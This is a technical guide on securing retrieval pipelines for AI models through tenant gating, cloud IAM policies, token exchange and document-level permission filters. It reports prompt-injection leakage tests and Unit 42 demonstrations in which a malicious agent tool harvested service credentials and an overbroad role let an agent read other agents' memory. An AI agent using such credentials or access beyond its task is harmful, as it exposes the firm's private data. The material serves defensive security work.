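Gating was the deciding factor in leakage. Without it, injection probes caused leaks less often than plain questions. Arceo and Narsing attribute those leaks to ordinary relevance ranking, so the attack wording did not help the attacks and may have made the queries less similar to the documents.

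The gated runs look faster in the table only because response times from the outside model provider varied. When Arceo and Narsing timed the search alone, gating added about 19 milliseconds: roughly 14 for a round trip to the authentication server, 5 to look up the tenant's store and less than 1 to evaluate the policy. A model running on the firm's own hardware took about 450 milliseconds to answer, so gating adds about 4%. Nobody would notice the delay with a commercial model that takes three seconds or more. Server-side orchestration adds more, about three seconds per answer. With 25 simultaneous requests, the gated server handled 2.6 queries a second and the gated client 4.2.

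The zeros are largely expected, because a gated search cannot return another tenant's text if the login system maps each user to the right tenant, the ownership tags are correct and the database applies its filters properly. The experiment shows that Arceo and Narsing's own framework, OGX, implements this rule correctly, but it doesn't test those conditions. A mock login system matched users to tenants, so the experiment could not reveal errors in a real one. Every document belonged to exactly one tenant, so the experiment didn't cover documents that everyone can read, such as a travel policy, or folders with their own access lists, such as one for contracts. The injection probes measured only what the search returned, not whether the model was hijacked.

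Client-side gating also reduced leakage to zero, but Arceo and Narsing consider it unsafe. An engineer who controls the client can change it to call the ungated search, which brings leakage back to almost 100%. The test didn't cover this case. Its probes tried to manipulate the client through prompts, but none replaced the client, which always called the gated search as programmed.

The remedy is to put the check on the server, where the user cannot remove it, and to give clients no way to search without it. The server doesn't have to run the whole agent loop. Arceo and Narsing expect many systems to handle authorisation on the server and the rest of the agent's logic on the client. A firm that minds the three-second delay can do the same, provided that every search request, whoever sends it, is checked against the server's list.

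## Writing the access policy for the service account

If a programmer breaks the server's check on collections, or someone steals the service account's credentials and queries the database directly, the search can reach all 50,000 of the example firm's chunks.

An access policy is a set of rules in a cloud's identity and access management (IAM) system that determines which identity may do what to which resource. The cloud provider applies it to every request, so the limit it sets doesn't depend on the firm's own code. Suppose the firm runs its pipeline on AWS, Amazon's cloud, where the AI service Amazon Bedrock stores each collection as a knowledge base.

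### Four identities instead of one

The firm's one service account loads documents, searches them, sends prompts to the model and manages the collections. Each of these jobs needs only a few rights, so four identities can replace the account. The action names in the table come from AWS's official list, *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock*.

| Identity | Job | Actions it needs | What it must never do |
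|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Copies approved sources into their collections | `StartIngestionJob`, `GetIngestionJob` | Search, delete a collection, change a policy |
| Search | Finds chunks | `Retrieve` | Write, delete, list other collections |
| Model | Sends the finished prompt to the model | `InvokeModel` | Search, read stored files |
| Administration | Creates, changes and deletes collections | `CreateKnowledgeBase`, `UpdateKnowledgeBase`, `DeleteKnowledgeBase`, `TagResource`, `iam:PassRole` | Run inside the assistant |

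If the search service account had write access, anyone who stole its credentials could add a false account number to the supplier records, which the assistant relies on for bank details.

`ListKnowledgeBases` can't be limited to particular knowledge bases, so an identity with this permission can list every one in the account. In the Open WebUI fault, a listing of this kind gave users the IDs they needed to read private collections.

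The ingestion identity doesn't need permission for `IngestKnowledgeBaseDocuments`, which inserts text directly. It can use `StartIngestionJob`, which copies documents from a source that an administrator has already connected. With only the second permission, someone who steals its credentials can repeat a copy but can't add anything that isn't in the source.

AWS's examples don't always make these divisions. The sample management policy in *Set up permissions for a user or role to create and manage* allows both starting an ingestion job and deleting the knowledge base in a single statement. A builder who copies that statement for a nightly loading script also gives the script permission to delete the knowledge base.

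An intruder who takes over a server gets every identity the server can use. Search and model calls often run on the same server, and giving them separate identities adds little protection until they run on separate servers. Ingestion and administration usually run elsewhere, so the firm should start by removing their permissions from the assistant's server.

### A search policy, line by line

On AWS, a program normally works under a role, an identity that it borrows for a limited time. The firm gives each collection its own search role. This is the whole policy for the role that searches the supplier records:

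```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "SearchSupplierRecords",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:Retrieve",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-2:111122223333:knowledge-base/SUPPLIER01",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/assistant": "approved" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

`Version` is the date of the policy language, so it doesn't change when the firm edits the policy. `Sid` is a label for human readers.

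The statement's `Effect` is `Allow`. IAM denies any action that no statement allows, so the policy needs no lines to forbid writing or deleting. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

`Action` only lets the role retrieve chunks from a knowledge base. To fetch whole documents, the role needs `GetDocumentContent` as well as `Retrieve`.

`Resource` identifies the one knowledge base the permission applies to. Its value contains the service, the region, the firm's account number and the knowledge base's ID. If a bug makes the server send the ID of payroll's knowledge base under this role, AWS refuses the request.

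`Condition` also requires the knowledge base to carry the tag `assistant` with the value `approved`. An administrator can revoke the assistant's access to the supplier records by removing the tag, without editing the policy. Because `Resource` names one knowledge base, the tag condition can only restrict access further. If `Resource` were a wildcard, access would depend on the tag alone, and anyone with the right to tag knowledge bases could give the assistant access to payroll. `TagResource` is therefore reserved for the administration identity.

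AWS's sample policy for searching has two more statements, which AWS tells readers to remove if they don't need them. One lets the role look up the knowledge base's settings. The other allows `RetrieveAndGenerate`, which searches and writes the answer in a single call. A builder can't restrict that action to one knowledge base directly, but can do so by granting `Retrieve` on only that one. The better reason to leave `RetrieveAndGenerate` out is that it gives the firm's code no chance to remove a retrieved chunk before the model receives it.

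### Who may borrow the role

A role also has a trust policy, which controls who can borrow it:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/assistant-server" },
      "Action": "sts:AssumeRole"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `sts:AssumeRole` action lets an identity borrow the search role, and `Principal` restricts that permission to the role that the assistant's server runs under. No other program in the firm's account can borrow it, and neither can anyone in another AWS account. Replacing the server's role with an asterisk would let any AWS customer borrow the search role.

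The knowledge base itself uses another role, its service role, which lets Bedrock read the firm's files and fill the index. Bedrock works for every AWS customer, so it could become a confused deputy if someone with a different account got it to assume the firm's role on their behalf. AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* (2026) sets out two conditions in the trust policy that prevent this. `aws:SourceAccount` must equal the firm's account number, so Bedrock can assume the role only when it is working for that account. `aws:SourceArn` further restricts the role to particular knowledge bases.

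The second condition in AWS's example ends in `knowledge-base/*`, which covers every knowledge base in the account and region. It uses a wildcard because a new knowledge base has no ID until it is created. AWS recommends replacing the asterisk with the real ID afterwards, which is easy to forget because everything already works by then.

### What a wildcard opens

The same asterisk does more harm in a search role's policy. Suppose the firm has 50,000 chunks: 26,000 from the engineering documents, 9,000 from contracts, 8,000 from the supplier records, 4,900 from the mailbox, 2,000 from payroll and 100 from the travel policy. All six knowledge bases exist, but the firm has approved only the engineering documents, the supplier records and the travel policy for launch.

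An engineer may read the engineering documents, the travel policy and the mailbox. The last column counts the other chunks the role can access. Only the firm's own code keeps the engineer from seeing them.

| Search role's policy | Chunks in reach | Chunks the engineer may not read |
|---|---|---|
| One role for every knowledge base (`knowledge-base/*`) | 50,000 | 19,000 |
| One role for the three approved knowledge bases | 26,000 + 8,000 + 100 = 34,100 | 8,000 |
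| A role for each collection, while searching the engineering documents | 26,000 | 0 |

Naming the three approved collections removes every chunk of payroll and contracts, the two sources that the firm rated highly sensitive, although it cuts the total number of chunks by less than a third. The builder should therefore count sensitive chunks separately, because the total alone is a poor measure of a policy.

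Giving each collection its own role protects against a stolen session or a bug in a single search. It offers less protection against an intruder who controls the server, because the server can assume all three search roles in turn and reach 34,100 chunks.

The wildcard also covers knowledge bases added later, without anyone editing the policy. If a colleague creates a trial index of the old office-move site in the same account and region, a role with `knowledge-base/*` can search it immediately. AWS advises using a wildcard only where the firm means to allow every resource of that type, which it has no reason to do for a search role.

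### Azure and Google Cloud

The other large clouds divide the work similarly, though they differ in how narrowly a grant can apply.

| | AWS | Azure AI Search | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | `Retrieve` | Search Index Data Reader | `ragCorpora.query` |
| Ingestion | `StartIngestionJob` | Search Index Data Contributor | `ragFiles.import` |
| Administration | `CreateKnowledgeBase` and similar | Search Service Contributor | `ragCorpora.create` and similar |
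| Narrowest grant for searching | One knowledge base | One index | Probably one project |

On Azure, a role covers every index in the search service by default. An administrator can restrict it to one index, but only through a command-line tool, because the web portal doesn't offer the setting. The ingestion role is also broader than its AWS counterpart. It can query an index as well as load it, so stolen ingestion credentials expose the text.

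Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* recommends writing custom roles because the predefined ones often include more permissions than a program needs. A custom role for searching could grant only the permission to query a RAG corpus (Google's term for a collection). Google lists permissions for setting an access policy on some individual resources, such as a model endpoint, but none for an individual corpus. A service account that can query one corpus can therefore probably query every corpus in the same project, so a sensitive collection such as payroll would be safer in its own project.

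### Where the cloud's policy stops

In the wildcard example, the engineer's count fell to zero because every engineer may read every engineering document. The count would not fall to zero for contracts, since each folder has its own list of readers and the `Retrieve` right applies to the whole knowledge base. Storage policies are similarly broad, and AWS's sample policy for the service role grants access to an entire storage bucket. Microsoft notes that Azure's roles cannot restrict search results by user and suggests using filters instead. The permission filter therefore has to enforce rules for single documents.

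The service role causes a less visible gap. Denying the search role access to the bucket that holds the firm's files doesn't keep their text from the assistant. Bedrock reads the bucket under the service role and copies the text into the index, which the assistant can search under the search role. If the bucket contains both a supplier folder and a payroll folder, and the administrator connects the whole bucket, the payroll text ends up in the supplier collection. Anyone reviewing access has to read both policies and limit the service role to the supplier folder.

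Other clouds have the same arrangement. Microsoft recommends that an Azure search service use its own managed identity to fetch documents from other services. On Google Cloud, a Google service account reads the Drive folders that the customer shared with it, according to instructions quoted in the forum thread *Import data issue in Rag engine vertex ai*.

The widest gap in the policy comes from API keys, which are long passwords that a database accepts from any program that presents them. When Bedrock keeps its vectors in an outside database such as Pinecone or Redis, the service role fetches that database's credentials from a secrets store. The firm's AWS policy controls who can read the stored secret, but it can't stop someone who already has a copy of the key, perhaps from an old configuration file, because that person connects to the database without going through AWS.

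In Azure AI Search, API keys can bypass the limits set by roles. New search services use API keys by default. An administrator can also enable roles, but if a request contains both a key and a role's token, the service uses the key, so a program with a restricted role gets whatever access the key allows. Keys also undo the separation between administering and searching. The Search Service Contributor role doesn't allow querying an index, but it does allow fetching an admin key, which according to Microsoft gives full read and write access to the data.

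The fix is to turn keys off, which takes one command:

```
az search service update --name SERVICE --resource-group GROUP --disable-local-auth
```

The service then rejects any data request that uses a key. Before making this change, the builder should find out which programs still use keys, because those programs will stop working. If an outside database accepts only keys, the firm can at least issue a separate key for each job and restrict it as far as the vendor allows.

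### Narrowing the ingestion account with Sites.Selected

Some of the firm's sources are SharePoint sites, which are outside AWS. The service role reaches them with a stored login, as AWS's *Create a service role for managed Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* describes. The AWS policy can restrict the role to that login, but only the settings in Microsoft's system determine what the login can access.

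An ingestion program that reads SharePoint through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud data, often has the Sites.Read.All permission, which lets it read every site in the organisation. At the example firm, this includes the office-move site, which the firm decided to leave out of the index. Only a line in the program's configuration then keeps the site out, and a careless edit could cause the program to index it.

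Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how its engineers limited an ingestion program's access for a customer with highly sensitive documents. They gave the program the Sites.Selected permission, which lets it read nothing until a SharePoint administrator grants it access, one site at a time. SharePoint enforces the limit, so a mistake in the program can't widen it. The administrator can also see and withdraw each grant.

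The firm's short list of approved sources thus limits what the program can read, but only by whole sites. If finance keeps the payroll folder on the same site as the supplier records, giving the ingestion program access to the site lets it read both. The program reads with its own rights, so the folder's list of named readers doesn't restrict it unless that list also applies to the program. Moving payroll to a separate site solves this and makes mistakes less likely for human readers too.

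### Default roles that reached too far

Many builders never write a policy, because the cloud's setup tool creates a role for them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two such defaults. (The company sells tools that look for excessive permissions, so it benefits from finding them.)

Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026, concerns the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running AI agents. One command set up an agent along with its memory store, a place for its container image (the packaged program) and a role. The role's policy was full of wildcards. Any agent with the role could:

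- read and alter the stored conversations of every other agent in the account;
- download every container image in the account, including those of unrelated programs;
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which have roles of their own and sometimes more rights than the agent;
- start any other agent.

To reach another agent's memory, an attacker also needed the memory's ID, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 found the ID in a text file by downloading the target agent's image. Each wildcard made the others more dangerous.

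Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the generated roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. The account of the case mentions no change to the roles. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* now reserves broad deployment permissions for development and testing, but its sample role for running an agent still uses an asterisk to cover every image repository in the account and region. A builder who copies the role should replace the asterisk with the name of the agent's repository.

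The other default was in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI platform. In *Double Agents*, published on March 31, 2026, Unit 42 deployed an agent containing a malicious tool. The tool requested credentials from the machine it ran on and received those of a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its services can work in a customer's project. These credentials let Unit 42 read every storage bucket in the project and download private container images belonging to Google.

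This route is dangerous in a retrieval pipeline because it bypasses the search. If the example firm kept its payroll files in the same project, an agent built to answer travel questions could read them straight from storage. Neither the list of allowed collections nor the permission filter would apply.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and changed the deployment process that the researchers had exploited. It also recommended that customers replace the default service account with their own, whose permissions they can choose. Google has not always accepted that such defaults are a fault. When XM Cyber, another security company, reported that users with few permissions could hijack Google's service agents on the same platform, Google answered that the services were "working as intended".

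Unit 42 attacked agents it had deployed itself, and neither of its reports describes a real victim. But the reports show what the default roles could access, which is enough reason to replace a generated role before an agent handles real data.

### Keeping the policy narrow

A service account's access tends to widen over time, even if its policy was well written. For example, somebody debugging a failed search might attach `AmazonBedrockFullAccess`, a ready-made AWS policy, to the search role and leave it there after the search works.

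A permission boundary guards against this. It is a ceiling that an administrator places on a role, and no policy attached to the role can exceed it. AWS recommends one for every agent's role, along with service control policies, which set a ceiling for whole accounts across an organisation. Leaving aside policies attached to the resource itself, a role's rights are:

effective rights = (role's policies ∩ permission boundary ∩ service control policies) − explicit denials

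If the boundary on the search role allows only `Retrieve` on the three approved collections, the Friday change still expands the role's access from 8,000 chunks to 34,100, but it doesn't give the role access to payroll or let it write anything.

An explicit denial overrides any grant of the same right. The firm could use one to block access to payroll until someone has tested the filter. AWS's *Resource policies for managed knowledge bases* explains how to attach the denial to the knowledge base and name the roles to refuse. This works only for managed knowledge bases. For the type that AWS labels `VECTOR`, the denial has to go in the role's own policy. A denial that names roles also doesn't cover roles created later, so it should back up a narrow grant and never replace one.

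Azure offers less control here. Someone with a search role for a whole subscription, the account that contains the firm's Azure services, inherits that role for every search service in the subscription. According to Microsoft, an administrator can't remove or deny the inherited role for a single service and has to withdraw it at the subscription level.

The AgentCore action `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId` is a good candidate for denial because it issues a token for whatever user the caller names, without verifying a login. AWS advises production systems that have verified login tokens to deny it explicitly, but AWS's sample role allows it. A builder who copies the sample and skips the advice lets the agent choose which user to act for, which would defeat any later attempt to search with the user's own rights.

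Short-lived credentials limit how long a theft matters. Borrowing an AWS role yields credentials that expire, after an hour by default, whereas a permanent key in a configuration file works until someone notices and cancels it. Trend Micro's *Best practice rules for Amazon Bedrock* likewise prefers Bedrock's short-term API keys to its long-term ones. When the pipeline runs outside the cloud that holds the data, Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows* recommends workload identity federation. The platform that runs the program issues a signed statement of the program's identity, and the program exchanges it for a token that expires soon and carries limited rights. There is then no permanent secret to steal. (Okta sells identity software.)

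Credential expiry doesn't stop an intruder who can still request new credentials. In the Vertex AI demonstration, the malicious tool requested them again every time anyone used the agent, so it kept getting valid ones. Only narrower permissions would have reduced what it could read.

The remaining job is to remove rights that nobody uses. AWS suggests running its IAM Access Analyzer, which compares a role's rights with the log of what the role has done and proposes a smaller policy. If the search role hasn't looked up a knowledge base's settings in three months, it can probably lose that right. Someone who knows what each role is for should read the proposal before applying it, because the log records what a role has used, which can differ from what it needs. The proposal could remove rights needed by a payroll job that runs once a year, or keep rights that only an intruder has used.

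## Passing the user's identity through to the search

Even under a narrow access policy, the role that searches the supplier records can read all of them, whether a finance clerk or an engineer is asking. A single bug in the server's check on collections therefore makes the pipeline a confused deputy again. To prevent this, each search has to include the identity of the person asking, in a form that someone else can vouch for.

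### Adding the user's identifier to the query

The simplest method is for the application to verify the user's login and then write the user's name into the search request. Amazon Bedrock's managed knowledge bases work this way, with an email address as the name:

```json
{
  "knowledgeBaseId": "SUPPLIER01",
  "retrievalQuery": { "text": "Which bank account does the supplier use?" },
  "userContext": { "userId": "clerk@example.com" }
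}
```

Bedrock looks up the clerk's groups and returns only documents the clerk may read. It can't check that the clerk is really the one asking, which is why AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes the feature as filtering and "not a security boundary". The firm has to completely trust the application and any other program that can assume the search role, because each can put any address in that field.

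If the pipeline takes the user's email address from the browser's request instead of the verified login, an engineer can enter the finance director's address and get the finance director's results from every collection the pipeline can search. Leaving the address out does less harm. According to AWS's *ACL-aware retrieval on managed knowledge bases*, sources with permission filtering switched on then return nothing, though sources without it still return everything to everyone.

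Email addresses also make poor identifiers because they can be reassigned. If a payroll clerk called J. Smith leaves and a new engineer called J. Smith gets the same address, the engineer may inherit the clerk's access. AWS leaves it to the customer to detect reused addresses.

Applications that build their own filters have the same weakness. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions* advises against relying on such a filter when its failure would breach a regulation.

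### Exchanging the user's token

When someone logs in, the firm's identity provider (the system that checks passwords) issues an access token, a signed record that expires and that names both the user and an audience, the service meant to receive it. The assistant's token is no good for searching because its audience is the assistant. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define how to trade it for one that is:

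1. The engineer logs in, and the assistant receives a token.
2. The assistant sends that token to the identity provider, together with its own credentials, and asks for a token for the search service.
3. The identity provider checks both and issues a new token, which can carry fewer rights than the old one.
4. The assistant sends the query with the new token.
5. The search service verifies the token and searches with the engineer's rights.

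The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
  "aud": "search-service",
  "scope": "search.read",
  "exp": 1796464860
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, and the `act` field identifies the program acting for them. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. Without `act` it is impersonation, and the search service can't distinguish the assistant from the engineer. Submitting only the user's token results in impersonation, because delegation requires a second token that identifies the assistant. Delegation is worth the extra work because the search log then records both the user and the assistant, and the firm can let the assistant read less than the engineer could read directly.

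Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow follows the same steps with different parameter names. It lets an application exchange only tokens whose audience is that application. Without this rule, whoever runs the firm's lunch-ordering app could use the tokens that staff send it to run searches through the assistant. The new token never includes the assistant's own application roles, so the assistant can't add its rights to the user's.

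With token exchange, the firm relies on the identity provider to identify the user and on the search service to check the token. The application can still expose someone's documents by mixing up two sessions and sending the wrong person's token, but it can't create a token for someone who hasn't logged in. An intruder on the server gets the rights of the people using the assistant during the break-in, whereas with identifiers in the query the intruder could search as anyone in the firm.

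A fault in the search service can still expose documents to the wrong users. Azure AI Search takes two credentials, one for the application and one for the user. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* acknowledges that in two preview versions from 2025, a request with a valid application credential and no user token returned every document. An application that omitted the user-token header would therefore have exposed every document to all its users. Since November 2025, such a request no longer returns protected documents. Administrators can still override the filter for debugging. The built-in role that allows this is Search Index Data Contributor, the role used for ingestion, which is another reason not to give that role to the assistant.

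### Putting the user's attributes in the cloud session

The user's department can also go into the cloud credentials themselves. On AWS, a program that borrows a role can attach session tags, which are labels that last as long as the session and that policies can test. The identity provider writes `department: engineering` into the engineer's login token, and the server passes the token to AWS's token service. The token service verifies it, copies the label into a session tag and returns temporary credentials. The search role's policy then compares the tag with the one on the knowledge base:

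```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "bedrock:Retrieve",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-2:111122223333:knowledge-base/ENGDOCS001",
    "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-2:111122223333:knowledge-base/SUPPLIER01"
  ],
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:ResourceTag/department": "${aws:PrincipalTag/department}"
    }
  }
}
```

If the server's own check fails and the engineer's question goes to the supplier records, AWS refuses it. (The travel policy needs a separate statement without the condition, because all staff may read it.)

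If the server calls `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`, as described above, the firm has to trust AWS and the identity provider. If it calls plain `AssumeRole`, the firm also has to trust the application, which verifies the login and chooses the tags itself, so a bug there can give a user access to any department's documents. AWS has seen customers put that code in a shared library, which they have to maintain in every programming language they use. The trust policy of a role meant for `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` should not allow `AssumeRole`.

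The remaining risk is incorrect user data. If the identity provider mistakenly lists an engineer under finance, every application that relies on the tag gives that engineer access to finance's collections. AWS also allows only one value per tag, so someone who works for two departments needs a separate tag for each, up to 50 tags.

Session tags, like the `Retrieve` right, apply to a whole knowledge base, so they can't separate the folders of contracts. AWS is less careful about this limit in its publicity. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* quotes AWS as promising that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". In the demonstration behind that promise, sales and finance staff share an agent. The database and Salesforce apply each user's rights themselves, but the knowledge base relies on a filter at the application layer. A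 manipulated prompt may not get past that filter, but a bug in the application could, and AWS recommends separate knowledge bases where the firm needs stricter isolation.

The example firm should use session tags to choose between collections and, for the contracts, also send the email address from the verified login. If the search service accepts user tokens, token exchange is the better choice because it can control access to individual documents without relying on the application to identify the user.

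### Effective access is an intersection

Whichever method the firm uses, the user's identity should only ever narrow a search:

effective access = user's rights ∩ service account's rights ∩ task's allowed collections

Okta's rule for combining the permissions of users and agents is "never the union of the two". The table shows the number of chunks at the example firm, where the server's search roles cover the three approved collections (engineering documents, supplier records and travel policy).

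| Question | User may read | Server's roles can reach | Task needs | Search covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asks about a customer's project | Engineering, travel, mailbox: 31,000 | 34,100 | Engineering, mailbox: 30,900 | Engineering: 26,000 |
| Finance clerk asks for a supplier's bank details | Suppliers, travel, mailbox: 13,000 | 34,100 | Suppliers: 8,000 | Suppliers: 8,000 |
| Finance director asks about payroll | Payroll, suppliers, travel, mailbox: 15,000 | 34,100 | Payroll: 2,000 | Nothing |

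The finance director is allowed to read the payroll but gets no payroll data from the assistant because the firm hasn't yet approved payroll for it. A union of the engineer's rights and the server's would cover 39,000 chunks, including all the supplier records.

Of the three terms, the check on the user's rights deserves the most testing, because its failure can expose text the user isn't allowed to read. If the engineer asks for a supplier's bank details, the search should return nothing. If the check on the user's rights fails, the search covers 8,000 chunks, none of which the engineer is allowed to read. If only the task's list fails, the search covers 26,100 chunks, all of which the engineer could have opened anyway.

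### Scheduled jobs with no user

A program that writes a weekly digest on Sunday night has no user whose permissions it can use. Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow works only for people, so the job has to log in under its own identity. Auth0, which sells identity software, notes that the service receiving such a request can identify only the calling application.

The job should then search only sources that everyone who will read its output may read. For a digest sent to all staff at the example firm, those are the travel policy and, once approved, the mailbox. The job needs its own service account restricted to those sources. Running it under the assistant's broader account would send supplier records to all staff.

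A weekly payroll summary for the finance director is harder to run under the director's identity, because the director may be away when it runs. Jones and colleagues allow for a refresh token, which lets a program keep obtaining access tokens while the user is away. But this token is a stored credential with the director's rights, and someone has to remember to cancel it when the director leaves the organization. It is easier to audit a separate account that reads only payroll data and saves the summary where only people with access to that data can open it.

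### Agents that call other agents

Arceo and Narsing say that data can cross between tenants when agents call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, and they list this among the main ways it happens. The danger grows when one agent passes work to another. If the engineer's assistant asks a purchasing agent for help, and that agent searches under its own account, the engineer can receive anything that account can read.

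With token exchange, each agent trades the token it received for one addressed to the next service. The `sub` field still identifies the user, and nested `act` fields record the chain of agents. The standard requires the receiving service to base its decision only on the user and the latest agent, and to treat earlier agents as informational. A search service that follows this rule can't refuse a request because an untrusted agent handled it earlier in the chain, so the identity provider has to stop that agent from obtaining a token. The standard's optional `may_act` field supports this by naming who may act for the user.

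AWS drops session tags by default when a session assumes a second role. If the second role has its own tag `department: finance`, the engineer's question then runs under the finance tag. Marking the session tag as transitive keeps it through later role changes, and it overrides the role's own `department` tag.

Recent work on identity for AI agents has done little to change these choices. In Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, agents have their own identities but still act for users through the on-behalf-of flow, and they must receive the user's token from another application. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record who is acting for whom, since existing standards allow systems to do this differently. It is one person's draft and expires on October 29, 2026, so a firm whose agents come from several vendors should check that each service reads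 the `act` field as intended.

### Changes to groups during a session

Suppose a payroll clerk logs in at 9:59, receives a one-hour token that lists the clerk's groups, and moves to engineering at 10:00. The token still allows payroll searches until 10:59. If the assistant exchanges it at 10:58 for another one-hour token, the clerk can search payroll until 11:58. The standard doesn't require the new token to expire with the old one, and cancelling the old one doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. If exchanged tokens last one minute, as in an example by Jones and colleagues, payroll access ends by 11:00.

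Caching also delays changes to permissions. In AWS's design for departments that share a knowledge base, the gateway caches each authorisation decision for five minutes by default. AWS suggests 30 to 60 seconds, or no caching, where access must be removed quickly. Bedrock's managed knowledge bases use group memberships from the last synchronisation, though for some sources, including SharePoint, they also check each result against the live permissions.

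When the service looks up a user's groups at each search, a change in membership can take effect before the token expires. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on whether Azure does this. According to its page on queries, the service fetches groups from Microsoft Graph, but according to its overview of document-level access, they come from the token. A builder can check by removing a test user from a group and timing how long that user can still retrieve the group's documents.

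### Cached answers

Many applications cache answers to avoid paying for the same model call twice. If the finance director asks what the firm pays its senior engineers, and the application stores the answer under the question alone, an engineer who later asks the same question gets the director's answer. The application doesn't run a search the second time, so the permission filter never runs. Caches that match questions by meaning are riskier, because a differently worded question can also return the director's answer.

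A separate cache for each user prevents this but saves less money. Filing answers by the user's groups allows more sharing but fails for the contracts, where two lawyers in the same group may have access to different folders. The more reliable design stores each answer with the IDs of all the chunks the model received, and releases the answer only if the new user may currently read every one of them. This also blocks users who lost access after the application saved the answer. The same check should apply to saved search results.

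### Conversation history

A chat application usually sends the earlier turns of a conversation back to the model with each new question. If those turns include retrieved text, the payroll clerk who moved to engineering can reopen last week's chat and ask about a salary that the assistant retrieved but never mentioned. The new search returns nothing from payroll, but the model can still read the salary in the history.

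AWS recommends tying each conversation to the user and group that started it, checking both on every request, and ending the conversation when the user's groups change. That works for the clerk, but not for a lawyer whom the head of legal removes from one contract folder, because the lawyer's group stays the same.

Arceo and Narsing call for a fresh authorisation check on every turn. The application can do this by keeping chunk IDs in the history instead of the text, and fetching the text again under the user's current rights each time. The model's earlier answers also need checking, since they may repeat or paraphrase a chunk that the user can no longer read. The application can record which chunks were in the context for each answer and drop the answer from the history when the user loses access to any of them. These steps can't undo what the lawyer has already seen, but they keep the assistant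 from supplying the rest of the contract.

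## Applying document permissions inside the search

Suppose the example firm's 9,000 contract chunks come from 100 folders of 90 chunks each, and a lawyer hired for one deal may open only one of those folders. Separate collections, service accounts and session tags let the lawyer search either all 9,000 chunks or none. To limit the search to the 90 chunks in that folder, the pipeline needs a record of who may read each chunk.

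A retrieval system can store a list of readers with each chunk, use a rule in a relational database, or query a separate service that tracks permissions.

### Storing the list of readers with each chunk

Microsoft's engineers used stored lists for the customer whose SharePoint sites they indexed with the Sites.Selected permission. The customer wanted briefings tailored to several groups of users, drawn from a large set of documents that not everyone could read. In SharePoint, a file normally inherits its permissions from the folder and site above it. A search index has no such hierarchy, so the ingestion program works out the result for each file and writes it down:

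1. It asks Microsoft Graph who has access to the file.
2. It collects the ID of each user and group in the reply. These are long codes that stay the same when someone's name or email address changes.
3. It stores the IDs with the file's text in two fields, `allowedUsers` and `allowedGroups`.
4. When someone searches, the application takes that person's ID and groups from the login and adds them to the query as a filter.

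For a user in one group, the filter is:

```
allowedUsers/any(id: id eq 'USER_ID')
or allowedGroups/any(id: id eq 'GROUP_ID')
```

A chunk passes the permission filter if its list of allowed users contains the user or its list of allowed groups contains the user's group. If both lists are empty, nobody can retrieve the chunk, which is the safe default.

Microsoft's sample code needs two fixes before builders use it. It joins a file's group IDs into one comma-separated string, but the filter expects a list and compares each entry with a single ID, so a file shared with two groups would match neither. The code also skips any permission that names neither a user nor a group, so people who reach a file only through a sharing link won't find it. Both faults hide files from people who are allowed to read them, so users will probably report the problem.

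Nested groups cause a similar problem. If the folder's list names Legal, and the lawyer belongs to a smaller group within Legal, the filter works only if the application also looks up indirect memberships. Otherwise, because the list names permitted readers, the lawyer is more likely to find nothing than to see too much, although Microsoft warns that ignoring nested groups leads to "silent overexposure".

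### Row-level security in a relational database

A relational database such as PostgreSQL can keep a chunk's text, vector and list of readers in one row of a table. Row-level security attaches the access rule to the table, and the database then applies it to every query:

```sql
ALTER TABLE chunks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY readers_only ON chunks FOR SELECT
USING (allowed_groups && string_to_array(current_setting('app.user_groups'), ','));
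```

The application sets `app.user_groups` from the verified login at the start of each transaction. The `&&` operator is true when two lists share an entry, so the query returns only chunks that one of the user's groups may read. This restriction applies even if a programmer forgets to filter the query, and if the groups aren't set, the query returns an error or no rows.

By default the policy doesn't apply to the table's owner or to the database's superusers, so the search has to run under an ordinary account. The database also can't verify the groups, so an intruder who controls the application can claim membership in any of them.

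*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared a single PostgreSQL database with the more usual arrangement, in which separate systems hold the vectors and metadata and application code merges the results. Each type of query was run 200 times on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants.

| Query | Separate systems (median) | One database (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.92 ms | 0.91 ms |
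| With a date filter | 9.63 ms | 0.75 ms |
| With tenant and category filters | 1.77 ms | 0.46 ms |
| With all the conditions | 0.43 ms | 0.25 ms |

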